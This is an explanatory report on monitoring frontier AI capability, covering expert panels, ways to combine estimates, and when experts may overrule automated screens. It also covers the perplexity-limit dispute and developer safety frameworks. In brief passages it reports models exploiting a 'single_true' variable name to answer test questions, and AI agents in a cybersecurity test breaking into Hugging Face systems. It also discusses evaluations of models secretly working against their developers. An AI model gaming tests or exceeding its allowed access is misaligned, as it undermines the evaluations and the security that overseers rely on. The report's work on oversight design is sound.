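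*A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments* gives the rule that combines them. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off gets no weight. Here is an example with 20 test questions, invented information scores and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
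|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 34% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 66% |
| C | 3, 7, 6, 4 | 0.026 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but seven true answers fell outside them when a calibrated expert would expect two. Expert B gets the most weight because B is reasonably calibrated and much more informative than A.

Suppose the three experts then put the chance that a flag reflects a real jump at 10%, 5% and 40%. The plain average is 18% and the weighted average is 6.7%. The break-even point for a review is 9%, which lies between the two averages, so the choice of weights decides whether the review happens.

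Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies when they used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Performance weighting lost some of its advantage when they used separate questions.

The model is harder to apply to low-probability risks. A monitor can use upcoming benchmark results as test questions, but 20 questions provide almost no evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. If an expert gives each of 20 independent events a 0.1% chance, by far the most likely outcome is that none occurs, whether the real chance is 0.1% or 0.01%. Skill at short-term questions also may not carry over to long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, found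 almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The monitor could use performance weights for questions about capabilities and equal weights for the chance of catastrophe, and publish both sets of results.

### Combining estimates and recording dissent

The choice of average matters far more for small probabilities than for ordinary ones, because experts' estimates can differ by factors of a thousand. Suppose five experts put the chance of a particular harm occurring within a year at 0.005%, 0.01%, 0.02%, 1% and 20%.

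| Method | Combined estimate | If the highest estimate were 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| Mean | 4.2% | 18% |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the monitor converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The geometric mean of odds is six times the median, and the mean is about 35 times the geometric mean. If a miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, the monitor should act when the probability reaches about 1%. It would therefore act if it used the mean, but not if it used the median or the geometric mean of odds.

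Good evidence supports using the median for everyday forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. But the median in the example doesn't change if the fifth expert moves from 20% to 90%. That expert may be mistaken, or may be the only one who has seen a worrying test result.

The mean is the right choice if the monitor thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct picture. A one-in-five chance that the fifth expert is right puts the risk at about 4%. But one careless answer can then cause a false alarm. The geometric mean limits that influence, although a single answer of 0% brings the result to zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which applies these methods to the tournament's forecasts, calculates geometric means with the zeros left out. This removes the most optimistic experts,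 so it would be better to ask those experts for a very small number instead.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes two ways to combine experts' ranges. The simpler one averages the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. The other fits a distribution to each expert's answers and combines the distributions, which keeps more of the disagreement visible. The primer finds mixed evidence on which performs better, while Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) warn against averaging the bounds, especially with equal weights.

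When estimates are as far apart as those in the example, no single average represents them adequately. The monitor should publish the individual estimates without names and record the dissenting expert's reasons, including what evidence would change their mind. If the 20% estimate depends on an unpublished test, the next step is to repeat the test. A dated record also lets a later panel check whether the dissenter was right.

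### How accurate experts have been about AI

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks and competitions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Across all 38 settled questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The facilitator should therefore show a panel the screen's trend line before the first round and ask members whose forecasts depart from it to explain why.

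*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is the largest study so far of expert views on AI and biological weapons. Published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory experiments.

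Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The conditional forecast was still useful because it recorded beforehand how much the experts thought such a result should matter. They also estimated how much safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

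Experts have also made forecasts that were too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to AI models would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists were the least accurate group, with a median forecast of 40%. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

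These errors suggest that experts underestimate how soon AI will pass difficult tests but may overestimate how much passing them helps a novice in practice. The two studies' forecasts also appear to conflict. Before learning the trial's results, forecasters in the second study put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though AI had by then met the condition that experts in the first study associated with 1.5%. The studies had different participants and defined an outbreak differently, so the gap doesn't prove the forecasts were inconsistent. A panel can avoid this ambiguity by asking the same people again once a condition has been met.

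In the most recent LEAP results, from spring 2026, forecasts still lagged behind events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert also gave an 8-hour horizon an even chance of being reached by 2030. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the pace METR later reported for its main measure, it would pass 8 hours about five months after the Mythos result.

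In an earlier LEAP survey, experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A forecast with such a distant deadline gives little idea of timing. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance comes to only 4 percentage points a year. A monitor that needs warning within months should also ask experts for a probability for each coming quarter.

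### The OECD's attempt to have experts rate AI

An OECD project found it surprisingly hard to judge what AI can do today, which should be easier than forecasting. The project began with a pilot in 2016 and asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people, including an adult skills survey and a school science test. Later studies added tasks from various occupations.

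Recruitment was one difficulty. For a larger study of the science test, the team approached 170 experts and also recruited 19 graduate students, but only 33 people completed the survey. Paying participants helped more than offering co-authorship. Industry experts were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy.

The experts never agreed closely enough in their ratings, even after the team rewrote the instructions several times. Some experts imagined a system built only for the questions in front of them, and others imagined one with the broad ability the questions were meant to represent. Language specialists also didn't always know about recent progress in computer vision. In discussion, however, the experts agreed on most points about what AI could and couldn't do.

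The experts kept basing their ratings on benchmark results, so the OECD began to use those results directly and asked experts to help select and interpret them. A capability monitor should divide the work similarly and spend the panel's time on what benchmarks leave out, rather than on guessing scores that someone could measure.

### Standing panels

With a standing panel, a monitor doesn't have to recruit experts after a model is flagged, and repeating questions shows how their opinions change. The most developed one for AI is LEAP, a three-year project that surveys its members every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff at policy research groups, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP collects probabilities, dates and written reasons. Its surveys cover broad trends, so they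 don't provide a private review of a newly flagged model.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members from different regions. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* describes its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026. The panel assesses research on capabilities, economic effects, misuse and loss of control, and concludes that science can't guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That warning could fit a probability of 0.001% or 10%, so a monitor can't compare it with an action threshold. The panel also isn't fully independent of other expert assessments, since its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, led the *International AI Safety Report*.

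A smaller project comes closer to the timetable a monitor needs. Q16 PBC, which runs a service called Frontier Watch, announced a quarterly assessment of global AI capability by volunteers, with the first full cycle planned for October 2026. Panellists give a few hours each quarter, while "scouts" and writers work an hour or two a week. The company asks that panellists not work for any AI developer they assess. It plans to combine their judgements by structured elicitation and publish the result for free. The announcement covers the overall level of capability and doesn't mention probabilities of particular harms, so a monitor would still need its own panel for tail-risk questions.

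## Combining the two and deciding when experts may overrule the numbers

A monitor with both a screen and a panel needs to decide in advance what happens when their results conflict. Suppose the slope ratio is 1.6, just above the flag level of 1.5, but the panel thinks nothing unusual has happened. Depending on the rule it chose, the monitor might raise a flag, raise no flag or report an intermediate probability.

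### Four arrangements

There are four main ways to combine a screen with a panel:

- The screen decides when the panel meets, and the panel decides whether to raise a flag.
- Either one can raise a flag on its own.
- The monitor raises a flag only if both agree.
- The panel's evidence raises or lowers the probability that the screen gives.

In the running example, the screen catches 80% of jumps and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet quarters. Suppose the monitor adds a panel that, in equally invented figures, catches 70% of jumps and gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet quarters. Suppose too that the two err independently, so a mistake by the screen doesn't change the panel's chance of making the same mistake.

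If a flag from either the indicators or the panel is enough to raise an alarm, the monitor misses a jump only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so it catches 94% of jumps. Neither raises a flag in 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of quiet quarters, so the other 14.5% have false alarms. If an alarm requires flags from both, the monitor catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of jumps and gives a false alarm in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of quiet quarters.

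| Arrangement | Jumps caught | False alarms in quiet quarters | Chance of a jump after a flag | Panel meetings in 100 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 80% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| Panel alone | 70% | 5% | 42% | 100 |
| Either can raise a flag | 94% | 14.5% | 25% | 100 |
| Both must agree | 56% | 0.5% | 85% | 100 |
| Screen calls the panel at a ratio of 1.5 | 56% | 0.5% | 85% | 14 |
| Screen calls the panel at a ratio of 1.25 | 66.5% | 1.5% | 70% | 33 |

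Convening the panel only when the screen is triggered gives the same error rates as requiring both to agree, because the panel never considers a jump that the screen misses, but it takes fewer meetings. The monitor can recover some of the missed jumps by lowering the screen's threshold, since an unnecessary meeting does much less harm than an unnecessary flag. With the threshold at a ratio of 1.25, this arrangement catches more jumps and raises fewer false alarms than the screen alone at 1.75.

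The best choice again depends on how bad a miss is. Letting either the panel or the screen raise a flag is better than requiring both if one miss is worse than 7 false alarms. Calling the panel at 1.25 is better than both of those arrangements if a miss is as bad as roughly 2 to 9 false alarms. If a miss is worse than that, letting either one raise a flag is worth it, even though three quarters of the flags will be wrong.

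### Why a panel that has seen the result isn't independent

The table's figures are too optimistic if panel members know what the screen found, as they will if a flag prompted the meeting. Suppose the panel repeats the screen's result in 40% of quarters and judges for itself in the rest. It will agree with 82% of the screen's correct flags (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), but also with 43% of its false alarms (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05).

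When the indicators and the expert panel are correlated, requiring both to agree catches 66% of jumps, compared with 56% if they were independent, but it gives false alarms in 4.3% of quiet quarters instead of 0.5%. When both flag a jump, the chance of one is about 45%, whereas a monitor that assumed independence would report 85%.

The influence can also run the other way. Reviewers who expect false alarms may look for reasons to dismiss a flag, a habit Bova and colleagues warn about. The panel's silence then gives the monitor less information than it seems to.

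The IDEA protocol makes this simple to fix because it already has two rounds of private estimates. The facilitator can show members the past trend before the first round but hold back the newest score and any flag until everyone has answered. The change between rounds then shows how much the screen influenced each person. If the panel normally meets only after a flag, the monitor could also call some meetings in quarters without one and not tell members which kind they are attending.

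Hiding the screen's result from the panel doesn't remove every source of error they share. Contaminated test scores, for example, can distort both the screen's result and the judgment of a panel that hasn't seen it. Panel members are more useful when they bring different evidence, such as their own trials of the model.

### Updating the screen's probability

The fourth arrangement extends the earlier odds calculation, in which a flag from the screen multiplied the odds of a jump by 8. This multiplier, called a likelihood ratio, is 70/5 = 14 for a flag from the panel. The absence of a flag lowers the odds, with a likelihood ratio of 20/90 = 0.22 for the screen and 30/95 = 0.32 for the panel.

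The monitor multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by both ratios.

| Screen | Panel | Odds of a jump | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 1/19 × 8 × 14 = 5.9 | 85% |
| Flag | No flag | 1/19 × 8 × 0.32 = 0.13 | 12% |
| No flag | Flag | 1/19 × 0.22 × 14 = 0.16 | 14% |
| No flag | No flag | 1/19 × 0.22 × 0.32 = 0.004 | 0.4% |

The break-even points calculated earlier were 9% for a review and 33% for action, so a single flag justifies a review and a double flag justifies action. The first three arrangements can't make that distinction because they only give a yes or a no.

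Updating also accounts for the strength of the screen's result. In the running example, a slope ratio of 2 or more has a likelihood ratio of 40. If the panel sees nothing unusual, the chance of a jump is still 40%, high enough to act on. A slope ratio between 1.5 and 2 has a likelihood ratio of only 4.4, and the same panel finding lowers the chance to 7%, too low even for a review. A panel should therefore have more freedom to dismiss a weak flag than a strong one.

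A monitor using this method can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the panel knows about the flag and puts the chance of a jump at 60%, or odds of 1.5. That estimate already includes the screen's evidence, so multiplying those odds by 8 again would wrongly raise the chance to 92%. The correct answer is 60%, and the panel's own contribution is a likelihood ratio of 1.5 ÷ (8/19), or about 3.6.

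The method needs error rates for the panel, and a new monitoring team will have to guess them. The team should repeat the calculation with a range of plausible rates. If the recommended response changes within that range, the method's extra precision is illusory, and a simple rule that triggers a review when either the indicators or the panel raises a warning is safer.

### Rules against judgement

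A fixed rule saves only a few days compared with a panel that can meet at short notice. A screen takes minutes once the scores are available, but METR's evaluations take at least a week or two. Such a panel can also respond to news of a new training method before there are any scores.

The rule has a clearer advantage in consistency, since the same data always give the same answer. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), observes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. If a quarterly flag depends on which experts attend the meeting, it is hard to compare with the previous quarter's.

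Rules also help people resist pressure. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work, at "a real competitive cost". Panel members who have to recommend such a pause will know what the company would lose and may know the people who would bear the loss. If the recommendation follows from a rule, they don't have to defend it as a personal opinion. But some of the pressure will move to an earlier stage, when people choose the tests and set the flag level.

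Experts are better than indicators at handling unforeseen developments, since even a good set of indicators will be out of date after a large change in how developers train models.

Developers can game both automated indicators and expert panels, but a published rule gives them a fixed target. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Sarma and colleagues give the case of Meta, which submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. A developer can also mislead a panel by choosing what to show it, but it is harder to prepare a model for unannounced questions.

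### The case for committing in advance

Before the results arrive, nobody knows whose plans a rule will disrupt, so people can compare the consequences of a miss and a false alarm fairly calmly. Once the results are in, a particular model is ready for release, and its developer has a strong reason to find fault with the test. A binding commitment made beforehand keeps the earlier, calmer decision in force.

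Developers have partly accepted this argument. As the Frontier Model Forum describes, some have published frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. But a company that writes its own framework can usually interpret or amend it.

Competition is the main argument for commitments that bind every company, because a company that slows down alone loses time that its competitors don't. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The decision shows that a company's judgement can lead to more caution as well as less. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei nevertheless considers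 voluntary measures insufficient and thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They argue that capability thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, experts dispute their significance when models reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. Indicators are useful because they structure regular assessments and give people a shared vocabulary.

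These are good reasons to avoid an automatic ban on release. The evidence about past milestones is weaker, because governments hadn't committed to any response when AI passed those examinations. Their inaction shows that a milestone has little effect without a commitment, but it doesn't show that commitments fail.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Once a trigger is met, decision-makers would have to revise plans that assume slower progress. The second example would need a careful definition, because a figure such as the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks doesn't measure the share of research that AI has automated.

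A monitor can combine the two positions by committing to a review and leaving the response open, but a developer could then keep reviewing and never act. The commitment should therefore include a deadline and a default. For example, stronger safeguards could apply after 30 days unless the review has found them unnecessary. The panel can still consider the circumstances, but the developer no longer benefits from delaying.

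### What research on overrides has found

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since at least the 1950s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

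A later meta-analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. More experienced judges didn't close the gap. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous group of studies.

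Most of this research compares a formula with an expert who works without it, but a monitor needs to know whether experts improve a formula's answer when they are free to change it. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes an experiment on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from test scores. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians with the same scores were right in 58%, and in 75% when they also saw the rule's answer. They would have been right more often if they had always followed the rule.

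Meehl recognised an exception, now known as the "broken leg". Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but their effect on cinema visits is obvious. Dawes and colleagues warn that clinicians who are free to make exceptions find too many, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones.

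Experts would be justified in overruling a capability screen if they had proof that the model had trained on the test answers. A general impression that the model isn't much better than the last one wouldn't be enough, because the screen exists partly to correct such impressions.

Business forecasting provides the most direct evidence on overrides. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software produced each initial forecast, which planners could then adjust. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too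 optimistic about sales.

This may be because planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when they only felt that the number looked wrong. A panel should avoid small corrections, such as trimming a slope ratio from 1.52 to 1.48. The bias towards optimism probably carries over too, but its direction depends on what people hope for, which is high sales for sales planners and no flag for staff who want to release a model.

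### How far the findings apply to rare events

A capability screen doesn't have the many past cases that the formulas in these studies were usually based on, but this matters less than it might seem. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes found that even formulas with equal weights, which nobody had fitted to past outcomes, often predicted better than experts. But the people who built those formulas knew which variables mattered. In frontier AI, a new training method can change which variables matter, so exceptions like the broken leg are probably more common than in a clinic.

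AI monitors also get less feedback than sales planners, who learn within weeks whether an adjustment helped. A monitor that makes one decision a quarter produces only four cases a year, whereas Fildes and colleagues had about 60,000.

The biggest difference is in how to judge an override when the event is rare. Suppose the panel in the running example can cancel the screen's flags. If the panel's errors are independent of the screen's, it cancels about 10 of the 13.5 flags in 100 quarters, and 88% of those cancellations are correct. But the incorrect ones remove 30% of the jumps the screen had caught.

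Now suppose the panel can add flags when the screen raises none. It adds about 5 flags per 100 quarters, and only 14% of them are correct. If one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, these additions still do more good than harm, while the cancellations do more harm than good despite being far more accurate. The percentage of correct predictions, which many of the studies report, is therefore not enough to decide how much freedom to give a panel that watches for rare events.

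### The dispute over a single yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how far the AI industry should rely on one number to decide when to slow down. OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November. It proposes that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to require safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

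Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower value means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's codebase, and a recent model scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is common, the typical probability assigned to the next token rose from 37% to 47%.

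Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the loss has fallen, even though the drop may look small. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. The model with a loss of 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Because the loss doesn't depend on a list of known skills, it could give warning of an ability that nobody has a test for.

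A screen that used pretraining loss would have raised a flag in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

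The same screen would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Perplexity measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. This is the first objection by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures that Kaplan compared, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index:

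| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

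Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he thinks they could change their training so that the reported loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. They could then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

The third objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes Anthropic's point that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train models, and so move faster once it ended.

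Comparisons between companies are difficult as well. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and the loss is an average per token. If a new method splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss rises by 11% even though the model predicts the text equally well. Measuring the loss per character would remove that problem, but companies also train and test on different data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and doubts this but considers it possible.

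The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity leaves out later training and is hard to compare across companies, and proposes using it with other measures. The essay also notes that the loss has an unknown floor. As models approach it, the loss will fall more slowly, but each small drop may bring a larger increase in ability, so a slope ratio could fall while the danger rises. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool, but would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

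Kaplan's objections are stronger against a binding limit than against a warning that only convenes a panel. Developers have less reason to distort a number if it can only trigger a meeting. The loss also complements a capability index, because the index picked up the reasoning models that the loss missed, while the loss can reveal a stronger base model before anyone has tested the finished version. A monitor could convene the panel when either measure starts improving faster, and ask it to first check whether the tokens or test data have changed.

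A limit on perplexity would still require judgement. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki mentions one possible milestone, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Experts would have to decide whether a new method was good enough, and a precise limit wouldn't make that decision less open to pressure.

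### Safeguards for overrides

The panel or responsible officer should write down the reason for an override before the monitor announces its decision. They should name a specific fact that the screen didn't take into account, estimate how much it changed the result, and say what evidence would prove the override wrong. For example, they should write "The model had seen a fifth of the questions, and without them the slope ratio is 1.3," which someone else can check, rather than "The score is inflated." The record should keep the screen's original result beside the new one, as the IMF does when a country desk departs from its model.

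Every override also needs an expiry date. Otherwise the panel can take an explanation that was reasonable for one model and apply it to later ones out of habit. A cancelled flag could return automatically after three months, or when a new evaluation is available, unless the panel renews the cancellation with new evidence. If the panel cancels flags for the same reason twice, the monitor should probably change the screen and announce the new rule before the next results arrive.

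Cancelling a flag should be harder than adding one, because wrongly cancelling a flag means missing a real warning, while an unnecessary flag at first leads only to a review. One workable rule is to let any two panel members add a flag but require a two-thirds majority and new evidence to cancel one.

Stronger flags should also be harder to cancel. In the running example, nearly all the harm from free cancellation comes from flags with a slope ratio of 2 or more. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, letting the panel cancel those flags is as bad as adding about 5 false alarms per 100 quarters, while letting it cancel weaker ones is as good as removing about 2. The panel could therefore cancel a weak flag by itself, but would need a repeated test and an outside reviewer's agreement to cancel a strong one.

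Outside reviewers need enough access to test the reason for an override, and a dispute in December 2026 shows how difficult that can be. OpenAI had promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Apollo Research was to send six people for four months to check whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

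The non-profit Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. A monitor should decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive review. A developer benefits from withholding evidence if such a review cancels a flag, but has a reason to provide access if the flag stays in place until a reviewer has seen enough to dismiss it.

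## How AI developers and the European Union divide the work

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union each combine automatic measurement with expert judgement. The two companies make the final decision internally, while in the EU a public authority makes it.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic measure | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | Scores on "early warning evaluations" | Computing power used in training |
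| What raises a flag | A score above an "indicative threshold", or expert evidence | An "alert threshold", which can include expert views | Compute above a fixed figure, or an alert from a scientific panel |
| Who judges it | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, and outsiders "as needed" | The Commission's AI Office |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body | The European Commission |
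| What follows | Safeguards before release, or during development at the highest level | A response plan, usually with more safeguards | Legal duties to test models, reduce risks and report incidents |

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, so OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have the safeguards in place even during development.

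OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model within the framework's scope before release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI set in advance to signal that the model may have reached one of the two levels. OpenAI wants automated tests because it now releases models more often. It checks their results with occasional "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outside groups.

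The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The scores don't bind the group, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" about matters such as the reliability of a test. In the first launch under this version, in April 2025, the group found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any area, according to OpenAI.

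The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can renew them, so a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid giving unwelcome advice. The main check on leadership is the board, which can reverse its decisions.

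### How the thresholds work in practice

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives the results of four tests for the High level in biology. OpenAI based the thresholds on how well human experts did.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
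| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted as successes, Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. On the third test, Astra crossed the threshold only because of this adjustment. Counting refusals as successes is cautious, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. But it also gives the model credit for questions it would have got wrong, so safety training can raise the adjusted score without any gain in ability. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of these scores mostly to such training. A screen that looked for capability jumps in the adjusted scores would have given a false alarm.

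OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help choose the thresholds for the Critical level in biology. The survey covered three new tests, including one on how small changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on that test, below the threshold of 0.60, and was also below the thresholds on the other tests in the new set. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set.

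OpenAI's human review of transcripts also exposed a flaw in an older test. Each question offered five candidate proteins. The model was not supposed to know that only one was correct, but some versions inferred this from a variable name that contained "single_true". The flaw contributed to the decision to retire the test.

### The Astra case

Astra's cybersecurity results came soon after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened security.

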